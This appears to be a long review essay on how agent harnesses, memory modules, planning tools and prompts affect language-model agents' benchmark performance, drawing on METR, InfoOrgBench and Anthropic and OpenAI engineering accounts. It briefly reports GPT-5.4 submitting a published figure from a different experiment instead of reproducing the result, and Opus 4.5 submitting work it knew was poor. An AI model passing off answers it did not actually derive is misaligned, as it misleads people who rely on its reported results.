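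GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, earned $8.54 an hour in a ReAct loop with a basic memory that returned raw records of earlier steps. With MemoryBank, which stores raw records together with summaries and general lessons, it earned $30.67. The same change raised hourly earnings from $6.18 to $26.78 for an agent that wrote a plan and then followed it. An agent that used plain chain-of-thought prompting had smaller and less consistent gains.

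Two runs of the planning agent suggest how a raw record can do harm. In the first, each memory entry repeated the task instructions and a map listing more than 50 places. The agent had four minutes left to collect and deliver an order. The ride to the restaurant would take 3.7 minutes and the ride to the customer another 3.9, but the agent counted only the first ride and set off. It already had all the facts it needed, so more memory of the same kind would not have helped.

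In the second run, a memory of short summaries replaced the raw record. The agent had 16 minutes to deliver an order, and its scooter's battery was at 2%. It calculated that charging would take 7.7 minutes and the ride 4.0, and it went to charge first. The two runs involve different situations, so they only illustrate the mechanism Chen and colleagues propose, in which repeated text leaves the model less room to check whether its plan is feasible.

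Memory mattered more, and more consistently, in ALFRED's many-step household tasks than in MiniGrid, a set of short grid puzzles where a model can usually choose its next move from what it currently sees.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that scaffolding narrows the gap between models. With well-chosen modules, Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters came closer to stronger models on DeliveryBench, though the stronger models' best scores were generally still higher. The researchers credit compact, structured memories for much of the narrowing and warn that less selective ones may bring in old or barely relevant material. The narrowing is less certain than the gain from better memory in GPT-5 mini, because a model's best score out of many combinations partly reflects luck, particularly with only three runs of each.

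### Training with and without a memory

Another experiment in *AgentSpec* shows that training can change how much a memory module helps. Chen and colleagues trained two versions of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on DeliveryBench by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions. One version learned from ordinary prompts, and the other wrote a summary of its history every eight actions and continued from that summary. They then ran each version in a ReAct loop with different memories. DynamicCheatsheet is a running list of tips, and OpenClaw is an open-source agent with its own way of managing context. The table gives hourly profit in dollars.

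| Memory in the ReAct loop | No extra training | Trained on ordinary prompts | Trained with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.00 | 5.62 | 5.83 |
| DynamicCheatsheet | −2.89 | 5.02 | 8.27 |
| MemoryBank | 2.90 | 4.03 | 7.07 |
| OpenClaw | 3.36 | 4.79 | 6.57 |

Before training, MemoryBank raised profit by $2.90 and OpenClaw's memory by $3.36 over the basic memory. After training on ordinary prompts, all three richer memories lowered profit. With the basic memory, the model trained with summaries earned almost the same as the one trained on ordinary prompts ($5.83 against $5.62), but it still gained from all three richer memories, by between $0.74 and $2.44. The losses after ordinary training therefore don't show that the model had learned to do without richer memories.

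The two trained models had nearly equal scores before the richer memories were added, so headroom cannot explain why only one of them gained. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model trained on one form of prompt cannot use the extra text that a memory adds. If so, a memory can stop helping a more heavily trained model because the memory's format is unfamiliar, even if the model has not learned to remember anything by itself. The evidence comes from one small model in one environment, and differences of a dollar or so could be chance.

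### Supplying information and repeating it

The clearest case in favour of memory is the battery-modelling agent in *Battery-Sim-Agent*, whose error rose about tenfold, from 3.33%, without its record of earlier rounds. In each round, the harness sends the model the latest comparison between the simulated battery and the measured one, along with the contents of the memory. The error rose so much because, without the record, the model can tell how far off the simulation is but not which changes it has already tried or what effect they had.

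In the same set of tests, removing either of two other parts of the scaffold did far less damage. The error was 5.44% without the supplied expert knowledge about batteries, and 6.64% with a single error figure in place of detailed feedback. A model with 32 billion parameters has probably learned a good deal about batteries in training, so the expert knowledge may have partly repeated what was already in its weights. The results of trials on this particular battery could not have been there. The researchers removed these parts from only one model, so the test cannot show whether removing them would increase a stronger model's error as much.

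These results suggest a distinction between memory that supplies information and memory that repeats or regulates what the agent already has. A note supplies information if the agent could not get its content from its context, its weights or a quick tool call. The battery agent's record supplied information in this sense. The notes in the experiment by Khanal and colleagues mostly repeated a transcript that the agent could still read. A playbook tip or a lesson about when to charge a scooter mainly regulates the agent, since it is advice on how to act on facts the agent can already see.

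If the missing-information argument is right, the first kind of memory should stay useful as models improve, at least in work that exceeds the context window or spans several sessions. Repeated text uses up steps and tokens however strong the model is. The value of regulation depends on whether the model would have acted the same way without it, so a stronger model should gain less.

Some results do not fit the distinction neatly. Shinn and colleagues' agent did better with written reflections added to its transcript, although it could have worked out most of their content from the transcript alone. The procedures that helped GPT-5.6 Sol in Rodionov's tests added no new facts. Restating information can help by picking out the part that matters, which is probably also why MemoryBank did so much better than raw records. Testing strong and weak models with the same notes, first with the transcript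 kept and then with it cleared, would separate this effect from the value of the missing facts.

The distinction also applies to the instruction files that developers keep in a code repository, often named AGENTS.md, and to written skills, which are procedures that an agent loads when a task needs them. A line giving the location of the tests repeats what the agent could find with one command, while a rule that the team never edits a certain file by hand may appear nowhere in the code. If the distinction is right, stronger models will need the first kind of line less and less but will need the second as much as weak models do. The average effect of instruction files would then depend largely on how many lines of each kind they contained.

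## Comparisons of whole harnesses across many models

People who use agents usually choose a whole product, such as Claude Code or Codex, which comes with its own tools, prompts, to-do list and way of handling a full context window. They rarely choose a planner or memory module separately, so several studies from 2026 swap the entire harness and keep the model fixed. In one, the choice of harness changes the average score by less than a point. In another, harnesses account for nearly eight times as much variance as models. Most of the conflict comes from which models and harnesses each study compares and what its statistics hold constant.

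### Commercial agents against general-purpose loops

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It mostly runs models in two general-purpose harnesses, a plain ReAct loop and Triframe. Before every action in Triframe, an adviser proposes a strategy, several actors each suggest an action, and several raters compare the suggestions. The harness then carries out the highest-rated one. Sceptics objected that Claude Code and Codex should do better because their makers had put so much work into them. In February 2026 METR tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe.

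METR used bootstrap samples to judge the differences. An analyst makes each sample by picking results at random from the real ones, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, so some tasks appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then recalculates both time horizons for each sample and counts how often each harness comes out ahead. If one harness leads in nearly every sample, its lead is not due to a few lucky tasks.

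Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly ahead. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe, the general harness, led in about 85%, short of the roughly 97.5% usually needed for significance. These percentages measure how certain it is that one harness is better, not how much better it is. A result near 50% can come from two equal harnesses or from a test too noisy to separate them.

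METR checked whether the test was unfair to the commercial products. It corrected the scores of answers that the grading code had rejected for stray spaces, and it raised Opus's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, which barely changed the time horizon. But Claude Code and Codex mostly serve people who check the work as it proceeds, while METR's tasks run unsupervised. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help even though there was no user.

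Both products also prompt the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks, and in one run the list seems to have hurt. Opus wrote a four-step plan in Claude Code and realised only at the fourth step that its solution was poor. It submitted the solution instead of trying another approach. METR suggests that the model may have a strong drive to tick items off and an aversion to unticking them. This is only one run, and an agent without a list can also submit bad work, but it fits the idea that a plan can keep an agent on an approach it should abandon.

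Preliminary measurements by METR also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. In Starace's GAIA experiment, a later Opus gained the most from a planning scaffold, while a later GPT gained almost nothing. The two studies used different models and tasks, but together their results make it hard to say that either family needs deliberate planning more than the other.

### Nine models in five harnesses

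In *InfoOrgBench*, Ou, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of nine models in five harnesses: a simple ReAct loop, Codex, DeepSeek's own harness, and two other public ones, Pi and Deep Agents. Each model attempted all 150 tasks once per harness. In each task, an agent sorts 36 to 60 short records, such as sentences from meeting summaries or comments on software issues, into folders. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the folders match the hierarchy the records came from.

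| Model | Lowest average score | Highest average score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80.9 (Codex) | 83.2 (DeepSeek) | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70.5 (Codex) | 72.4 (Deep Agents) | 1.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 68.6 (ReAct) | 70.2 (DeepSeek) | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 65.0 (ReAct) | 66.5 (Deep Agents) | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.5 (DeepSeek) | 65.8 (Pi) | 2.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2 (ReAct) | 63.1 (Deep Agents) | 1.9 |
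| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.4 (ReAct) | 60.3 (Pi, Deep Agents) | 0.9 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 53.8 (Codex) | 57.3 (Pi) | 3.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5 (Codex) | 57.9 (Pi) | 5.4 |

The models' averages span 27.2 points, while the average effect of each harness is between −0.7 and +0.6. The two weakest models vary most between harnesses, which somewhat supports the view that the harness matters less for stronger models. But there is no trend among the other seven. The third-weakest model has the narrowest range, and the strongest has one of the widest. When Ou and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex three times with identical settings, the averages differed by up to 0.4 points, so many of the gaps in the table are barely larger than chance would produce.

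The task also leaves little room for a harness to help. Agents opened at least 96% of the meeting notes, but failed because they grouped them by topic when the original hierarchy grouped them by meeting. A to-do list does not correct that kind of misjudgement, and extra reasoning did not help GPT-5.6 Terra either. InfoOrgBench is therefore good evidence about short jobs that depend on judgement, but weaker evidence about jobs too long for the context window.

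### How the choice of models settles the answer

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue for nearly the opposite conclusion, which they call the Binding Constraint Thesis. On long tasks, and among frontier models of similar ability, they expect scores to vary at least as much with the harness as with the model. They define two quantities from B(M, H), the score of model M in harness H:

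HV(M) = variance of B(M, H) across harnesses, for one model

MV(H) = variance of B(M, H) across models, for one harness

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. Moving from the most basic harness to the fullest raised GLM-5.1's score from 52.5% to 65.5%, GPT-5.4's from 55.0% to 63.5% and Kimi K2.6's from 52.0% to 60.5%. Within any one harness, the three models were at most 5 points apart. HV averaged 18.48 over the models and MV averaged 2.37 over the harnesses, a ratio of 7.8.

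Two design choices raise that ratio. The researchers picked these models because they were close together on a coding leaderboard, which makes MV small. Their most basic harness also had no compression of old context, no retries after a failed tool call and no checks on the result. Excluding that harness lowers the ratio from 7.8 to about 3.3.

Applying the same calculation to all 45 average scores in InfoOrgBench, which cover nine models, gives a variance between models about 66 times the variance between harnesses. With only Claude Haiku 4.5 and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, whose averages are less than a point apart, the variance between harnesses is about 3.5 times the variance between models. The tasks, harnesses and runs are the same in both calculations, so whether the model or the harness matters more depends on which models are compared.

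Zhang and colleagues accept part of this. They limit their thesis to long tasks and comparable models. They say it would be refuted if, under those conditions, scores in a grid of models and harnesses varied more across models than across harnesses. But they judge whether models are comparable by leaderboard scores, which they acknowledge depend on the harness. They also count six reversals in the ranking of models across nine comparisons. Six is the most that three harnesses and three models can produce, but three nearly equal models would often swap places by chance.

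*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five open-weight models with between 26 and 120 billion parameters in five harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, without selecting near-ties. It used 107 medical tasks with three runs each. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them (how well a particular harness suits a particular model) for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. The harness and the interaction together accounted for 40% on questions about patient histories too long for one context window, where the harness controls how much of the history the model sees. This fits a narrower version of the thesis, in which the harness matters most when a task overflows the context window.

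### Controlling for price

Gundlach and colleagues reanalyzed data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of scores and costs for agents on nine benchmarks. Their initial regression predicted accuracy from the benchmark and the logarithm of the run's cost, with an adjusted R² (roughly, the share of variation explained) of 0.519. Adding a term for each harness improved the prediction more than adding a term for each model did.

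Controlling for price makes this a different question from the one Ou and colleagues asked. Stronger models usually cost more per token, so price accounts for part of the difference between models, and the model terms capture only how much better or worse each model performs than its price predicts. This measure is useful to a buyer with a fixed budget, but it understates how much the models differ in ability.

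The regression also favors harnesses in another way. Most harnesses on the leaderboard appear on only one benchmark, so a harness term can capture an advantage specific to that benchmark. Each model has one term for all benchmarks, so a model that browses the web well but writes code badly gets an average that describes neither ability. Gundlach and colleagues call their post a first pass and had Claude Opus do the data analysis under their direction.

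A better harness can also let a strong model do the same work at much lower cost or in far fewer steps, even when its accuracy barely improves. In some cases, moving from a general harness to one designed for the benchmark gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports a smaller saving. After rounds of automatic improvement, a harness raised Kimi K3's score on a planning benchmark by only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but cut its average number of steps by more than half.

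### Specialist harnesses and weak baselines

On most benchmarks, Gundlach and colleagues compared a specialist harness with the leaderboard's generalist agent, which writes Python code for every action, even searching the web. They warn that the choice of baseline affects many of their results, and that many of the other harnesses would have looked superb against a baseline without tool calls.

The gap between the generalist and a specialist can be large. Zhang and colleagues cite leaderboard results on a small set of software issues, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the generalist, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. METR's comparison included no harness that weak, since its general harnesses already worked well on its tasks, and this is a simple reason why it found so little difference.

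A specialist harness may also help only on tasks like those it was built for. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes a harness that Claude Opus 4.8 improved automatically on three research-engineering tasks. The improvements carried over to similar tasks and to a new model but had no clear benefit on unrelated tasks. Gundlach and colleagues similarly worry that the specialists on the leaderboard might fit their own benchmarks too closely.

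### Tools, and who gains from them

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest gains from a change of harness. The starting harness was a minimal loop with only a shell and a way to submit an answer. Nine models each studied failures, rewrote the harness and tested it again over many rounds. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did all the tasks. It scored 29.7 with the minimal harness and 46.3 with the one GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, a gain of 16.6 points. With a harness designed by people, it scored 47.5.

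The nine models thus differ in how well they write harnesses, but their scores do not measure how much each would gain from running in one. The gains do show which kinds of task a harness helps with most. The harness GPT-5.6 Sol wrote added 32.8 points on web-search tasks, 11.0 on general tasks and 3.2 on office work. Huang and colleagues attribute the search gains mainly to web navigation, which the minimal loop lacked. Unlike a plan, a tool that opens pages lets the model do something it could not easily do before.

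The size of the gain also reflects how Huang and colleagues chose the tasks. They tried 2,329 candidate tasks in twelve harnesses, removed those on which better harnesses did not score higher, and then favored those on which better harnesses raised scores most. This suits a test of harness engineering, but it means the 16.6-point gain overestimates what a typical job would gain.

*HarnessX* (2026) gives more direct evidence on weak and strong models because it tested several models in the improved harnesses. The weakest, Qwen3.5-9B, gained most on three of the benchmarks. It went from 53.0% to 97.0% on the household game ALFWorld and gained 18.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, where every model gained at least 10.9. The order reversed on a customer-service benchmark, where Qwen3.5-9B started at 93.5% and had little room to improve. It gained 1.1 points, while GPT-5.4 gained 14.5. All the gains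 are probably somewhat high, because the improved scores are the best of several rounds and a task counted as solved if either of two attempts succeeded.

### A harness built by the model's maker

A company that builds both a model and a harness can train the model inside the harness (discussed in the later section on training) and adjust the harness to the model's habits. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that such fitting is one reason Claude models score very high in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. They call this speculation because their data cannot show whether the harness is fitted to the models or is simply a good harness.

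In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested three strong models on a corrected, 39-task version of the benchmark. CORE-Agent and OpenCode are open-source harnesses. The model maker's own harness is Codex for GPT-5.4 and Claude Code for the Opus models.

| Model | Maker's harness | CORE-Agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 51.3% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
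| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 100% | 82.1% |

GPT-5.4 completed 37 tasks in Codex and 20 in CORE-Agent, a difference far too large for chance. Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Agent but 36 in Claude Code. That three-task difference in a single run could easily be luck. Reasoning settings also varied between some runs; GPT-5.4, for example, used high reasoning in OpenCode and medium in the other two harnesses. Still, Opus 4.6 would not have done this well outside Claude Code if the maker's harness always brought a large advantage.

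The run records show what went wrong for GPT-5.4. It took its answer from an image of a chart about 1% of the time in Codex and 56% of the time in CORE-Agent, although the text output of the paper's code often contained the number. Using images worked well after the code had run cleanly, but when the agent used them because it had abandoned the code, it was right only about half the time. Agents in Codex also tended to repair the original program, while agents in CORE-Agent more often rewrote it from scratch. Repairs succeeded 95.2% of the time and rewrites 67.8%.

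In one task, CORE-Agent's links to the data pointed to the wrong folder, so the input appeared empty. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a figure from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 noticed the broken links, replaced them and got the right answer. The 44-point gap for GPT-5.4 therefore combines a poor match between model and harness, differences in tools, and defects that a more careful agent could work around.

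Other evidence that models do better in their maker's harness is mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite a 9.5-point gain for Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software issues, when it moved from a standard harness to Claude Code. But METR found no gain for the same model on METR's tasks. In InfoOrgBench, GPT-6.1 Sol scored lowest in Codex. Compared with the simple ReAct loop, Codex raised the scores of the four OpenAI models by 0.2 points on average and lowered those of the three Claude models by an average of 1.0. That difference is in the direction one would expect if Codex were fitted to OpenAI's models, but it is about as large as the noise.

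Model makers' own harnesses can be at a disadvantage on unfamiliar tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) used ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. In twelve of the games, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 41 of 86 levels in Claude Code and 71 when it could rewrite its own harness as it played. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 18 in Codex and 64 when it could do the same. Claude Code and Codex are built for coding, so these results are little evidence of how they perform on coding tasks. But they show that a strong model can still gain a great deal from a harness that suits the task.

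### Average effects and interactions

Exgentic, a study by IBM researchers, ran five models in five agent architectures on six benchmarks. It also found that the model affected performance much more than the architecture did. According to *The Scaffolding Myth* (2026), a personal blog post, the model explained 28.2% of the variance in performance and the architecture 0.6%. Rodionov, who describes the study without those figures, agrees that the model explained more but adds that the architecture still made a considerable difference within a given model.

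Both statements can be true, because an average effect can hide an interaction between harness and model. If a harness raises one model's score by 10 points and lowers another's by 10, its average effect is zero. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, switching from the generalist agent to a specialist research agent on GAIA helped some models and hurt others, so an average describes the effect badly. An average is a fair summary for a benchmark of scientific programming, where a specialist agent that debugs its own code helped every model.

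How the variance is divided also depends on the statistical model. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) fitted eight versions of its statistical model to its own runs. The versions differed in, for example, whether they assigned difficulty to a whole environment or to smaller groups of tasks. The paper kept the version that best predicted held-out results. Studies that report a single percentage for the harness have usually chosen one statistical model without testing others.

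In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) focused on the interaction between models and harnesses. They used all nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and thirteen others to test whether a ranking would hold if the tasks or harnesses changed. Their reliability coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means the observed order would probably hold. The coefficient was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems, in which each model stays in its own harness. It fell to between 0.15 and 0.84, depending on the benchmark, for models ranked independently of their harnesses.

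More tasks cannot close that gap. With an unlimited number of tasks and n harnesses, the reliability of a ranking of models approaches

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MH / n)

where σ²_M is the variance due to lasting differences between models and σ²_MH the variance due to the interaction. If the two are equal and a benchmark has two harnesses, the ceiling is 0.67. With five harnesses it is 0.83. Every benchmark on the leaderboard has only two or three harnesses, and by Hardy and colleagues' estimate, endless extra tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking by at most about 0.10. The small number of harnesses also makes their estimates of the interaction uncertain.

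Small samples can make an interaction look larger than it is. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the harness moved each model's score by 20 to 27 points, which is only three or four tasks. The differences were not statistically significant for any single model, although the ReAct loop came last for all three.

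### Plans and memory inside a whole harness

Claude Code differs from METR's ReAct loop in its prompts, file tools, subagents and to-do list. Equal scores for the two could mean that none of these differences matters to Opus 4.5, or that better file tools helped it solve a few more tasks while a rigid to-do list made it fail as many others. Comparing whole harnesses measures only the combined effect of these differences, so using more tasks would not distinguish the two cases.

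A swap can include a feature that rarely runs. Wang, Zhao and Ding found that the commercial and open-source harnesses in their study summarised old context in only 2% to 5% of runs, because most tasks fitted in the window. Summaries could therefore explain very little of the difference between those harnesses. In two of the four kinds of task, the harnesses differed mostly in how often their runs ended with an answer. On questions that every harness had answered, their scores usually differed by 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the share of questions answered differed by as much as 0.54.

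To isolate single features, the researchers built their own harness with switches for planning, context management and the way tools appear to the model. They lowered the context limit so that summaries would be needed, then tested two models with one feature removed at a time. On browser tasks with long workflows across hospital and insurance websites, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.18 with an explicit plan and 0.00 without it. Without the plan, its median run fell from 176.5 turns to 63, so the plan seems to have kept it working longer. Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.44 with or without the plan. Removing the summaries lowered Qwen's score on the same tasks by 0.39 and GPT-OSS's by 0.17, because the history overflowed and the runs stopped early.

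The model that was better at the browser tasks depended less on the plan and more on the summaries, as one would expect if plans mainly keep a model working and summaries give it information. Two models are too few to establish that, and GPT-OSS scored so low that its result is based on a handful of tasks. Removing the plan changed Qwen's score on clinical calculations by only 0.02, but the number of runs that ended without the required output rose from 24 to 47 out of 96.

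The ARC-AGI-3 study tested memory in a similar way, by running one harness with and without a memory that the agent revises as it plays. In the same twelve games, the memory raised Opus 4.8 from 56 levels to 69 and GPT-5.6 Terra from 49 to 55. Opus was ahead without the memory and gained more from it. Terra gained levels in some games but lost four in another, which suggests that the memory sometimes misled it. Comparing Claude Code with Codex could not have isolated either effect, because the two products differ in tools and prompts as well as memory.

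## What developers removed as their models improved

Companies that make coding agents can change one feature at a time, which outsiders who compare whole products cannot do. Anthropic and OpenAI have both removed scaffolds from their coding agents as their models improved, and their engineers have described what they removed. These accounts are case reports. Each covers one product, few give success rates, and the model often changed at the same time as the scaffold. Unlike benchmark scores, though, they include the engineers' reasons for the changes.

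### The to-do list in Claude Code

When Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, its engineers found that the model needed help to stay on track. Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team recalls in *Seeing like an agent*, an Anthropic post from April 2026, that they gave it a tool called TodoWrite. The model used it to list its steps, tick them off as it worked and show the list to the user. The model still often forgot what it had to do, so the team made the harness insert a reminder every five turns.

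The list hindered later models. Because the harness kept reminding the model of the list, the model treated it as fixed and did not revise it when the work required a different approach. This is consistent with the run in which METR saw Opus 4.5 stick to a poor plan. Shihipar blames the reminders more than the list, but he does not report whether the team tried the list without them.

Opus 4.5 had also become much better at using subagents, which are other instances of the model that work on parts of a job in separate contexts. The TodoWrite list was designed to keep one agent on track and gave subagents no good way to coordinate. In January 2026 the team replaced it with tools for shared tasks. Tasks can depend on one another, subagents can use them to share updates, and the model can change or delete them. The stronger model therefore got a more elaborate explicit plan than the weaker one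 had, because it could use the plan to coordinate subagents.

Since version 2.1.268, Claude Code has turned off both the old to-do tool and the newer task tools by default on models newer than Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's current documentation explains that these models "track multi-step work without a written todo list". Developers can turn the tools back on, but Anthropic advises this only for applications that read the tool calls to log the agent's activity or display its progress. On the newer models, then, Anthropic treats the list as a readable record for people watching the agent.

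The cut-off follows a model's generation more closely than its strength. The small Haiku 5.5 starts without the list, while Opus 4.7, from a line of larger models, starts with it. Recent training may have taught even small models to keep track of their steps, or Anthropic may have left the settings for older models alone. The default also covers models that Claude Code does not recognise, so it cannot be based on tests of every model it affects.

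Developers can turn the tools on for a new model, so anyone could run the same tasks in the same version of Claude Code with and without the list. Anthropic's pages give no success rates for either setting.

### A harness for building whole applications

After building and then simplifying a harness for complete applications, an Anthropic engineer concluded that the space of interesting harnesses moves but does not shrink. The previous harness used Sonnet 4.5, with one agent that split a product specification into a list of tasks and another that carried them out one feature at a time. Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop early as its context filled, which the engineers called "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this because the agent did not get a clean start, so the harness used context resets, which launched a fresh agent with a structured note on the state of the work and the next steps. Each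 reset used extra tokens and time, and the note had to contain everything the next agent would need.

The habit largely disappeared in Opus 4.5, so the engineer dropped the resets, which had addressed only that fault in one model, and ran each build as one continuous session. In a later post, Anthropic described the resets as "dead weight" by that point. The builds still needed to carry information forward, and automatic compaction took over that job.

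The new harness had three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. The engineer told it to avoid detailed technical instructions, because an early mistake in them would spread to all later work. A generator wrote the code in "sprints" of one feature each. An evaluator then clicked through the running application as a user would, and it failed the sprint if any of several grades, such as functionality or code quality, fell below a threshold. Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished.

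To test this design, the engineer asked both the full harness and a single agent, each running Opus 4.5, to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the game inside it did not respond to the controls. In the harness, the planner turned the one-sentence request into 16 features over ten sprints, and the evaluator checked 27 criteria in the third sprint alone. The harness's game was playable, although a wall in one level was too high to jump.

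The harness cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent. The engineer did not compare it with the best of 20 single-agent runs, which he could have done for the same money. He also ran each version only once on this request and judged the results himself. It is hard to dispute that one game worked and the other didn't, but one pair of runs cannot show how often the harness would produce that difference.

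He first tried to simplify the harness by cutting it back radically, but he could not match the original performance or tell which parts had mattered. He then removed one component at a time, an informal ablation. When Opus 4.6 came out, he dropped the sprints, and the new model built coherently for more than two hours without them. He also ran the evaluator at the end of the build instead of after every sprint. Building a music production program with this lighter harness took about 4 hours and cost $124.

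He kept the planner because, without it, the generator began coding at once and produced an application with fewer features. The planner sets the scope of the work, which a one-sentence request leaves open, and Opus 4.6 tended to build less than the engineer wanted. The to-do list and the sprints instead keep an agent on course through work that is already defined. A model that can track steps on its own can therefore still benefit from a separate stage that sets the scope.

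The evaluator was more useful when the work was harder for the model. With Opus 4.5, most of the build was near the limit of what the model could do, and the evaluator caught significant faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could do more of the same work unaided, so the evaluator only added cost on those parts. It still helped on the harder parts. In the music program, it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound.

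It is less certain that Opus 4.6 made the sprints unnecessary. The engineer changed the model and the requested application at the same time, and he reports no run of Opus 4.6 with sprints or of Opus 4.5 without them. Opus 4.5 might have managed the music program without sprints too. He also expected the newer model to need less help, partly because Anthropic had said at launch that it "plans more carefully", so he was not a neutral judge. But his account is more credible because it includes a failed simplification and two components he chose to keep, not only successful removals.

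### Shorter prompts

Anthropic has also cut 80% of the general instructions that Claude Code sends to its newest models. The figure comes from *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), a transcript of the software developer Simon Willison's interview with Cat Wu and Shihipar of that team. Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and later models get the shorter prompt, while older models still get the full one.

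Shihipar said the team had been constraining the models too much. Early versions of the prompt contained many examples, and removing them helped because the newer models came up with better ideas than those in the examples. The team also cut prohibitions, which could conflict with a user's later request or with a skill file. Wu's example was an instruction to verify every change to a user interface, which is usually good advice but wastes effort when someone asks for a quick correction to a line of text. The new wording explains why running the application is useful and leaves more of the decision to the model.

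This is evidence of interference, and it supports the idea that an instruction can help a weak model but restrain a strong one. It shows little about plans or memory, because neither Wu nor Shihipar listed planning instructions among what they removed. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's prompts. Willison told Wu and Shihipar that he has to intercept the program's network traffic to read the prompts.

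OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports a similar gain. In a sample of its internal coding-agent tests, leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut tokens by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. OpenAI describes the ranges as directional and warns that results will vary. The leaner prompts dropped repeated instructions and examples and simplified tool descriptions, so it is unclear which of these changes helped. The results are better evidence that long prompts waste money than that any particular kind of guidance has become useless.

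### OpenAI's changing advice on plans

OpenAI's developer guides are more directly relevant to planning, because each one describes how to prompt a particular model. The earliest relevant guide covers GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. The model scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified at its release in April 2025, according to IT Brew's *How to instruct an OpenAI LLM* (2025).

OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* recommends reminding agents to keep going until the problem is solved, to use tools instead of guessing, and, optionally, to plan at length before each tool call and reflect on the result. Together, the three reminders raised OpenAI's internal score on SWE-bench Verified by "close to 20%". The guide separately reports that asking for explicit plans raised the pass rate by 4%. It does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases, so if the score with a plan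 was about 55%, the score without one was either 51% or 53%. Either way, most of the gain seems to have come from the reminders to persist and to use tools.

By August 2025 OpenAI had trained a reasoning model, GPT-5, to state a plan at the start and report its progress without being told to, according to the company's *GPT-5 prompting guide*. The guide still recommends a planning prompt when developers choose the "minimal" reasoning setting, because the model then has fewer tokens for planning internally. The same model therefore needs a written plan more when it can reason less, which suggests that the plan partly replaces reasoning. Starace's experiment on GAIA could not test this effect, and OpenAI gives no scores for it. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2 tells developers who used the minimal setting to move up to "low".

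The same GPT-5 guide shows that the harness still mattered. The model's score on the retail tasks of τ-bench rose from 73.9% to 78.2% when developers sent its earlier reasoning back with each request. OpenAI explains that the model no longer had to rebuild its plan after every tool call. The plan had moved from the visible conversation into the model's reasoning, so the harness had to preserve that reasoning. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* likewise warns that the model may give worse answers or repeat earlier work when it loses access to its reasoning from previous steps.

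OpenAI dropped the planning section of its GPT-5 prompt for GPT-5-Codex but kept the planning tool. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (2025), the model no longer needs that section because OpenAI trained it to produce good plans. The whole prompt is about 40% as long as its predecessor. OpenAI also trained the model to use the planning tool throughout a task. The prompt tells the model to skip the tool on the easiest quarter of tasks and to update any plan it makes as it finishes each part.

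OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, which covers models up to GPT-5.3-Codex, tells developers to remove every instruction for the model to give the user an upfront plan, because it can make the model stop before the work is done. This problem concerns when the model ends its turn, and isn't evidence that planning harms the work itself. The guide still recommends the `update_plan` tool and includes rules such as marking every item as done, blocked or cancelled before finishing, which would be pointless if the list no longer mattered.

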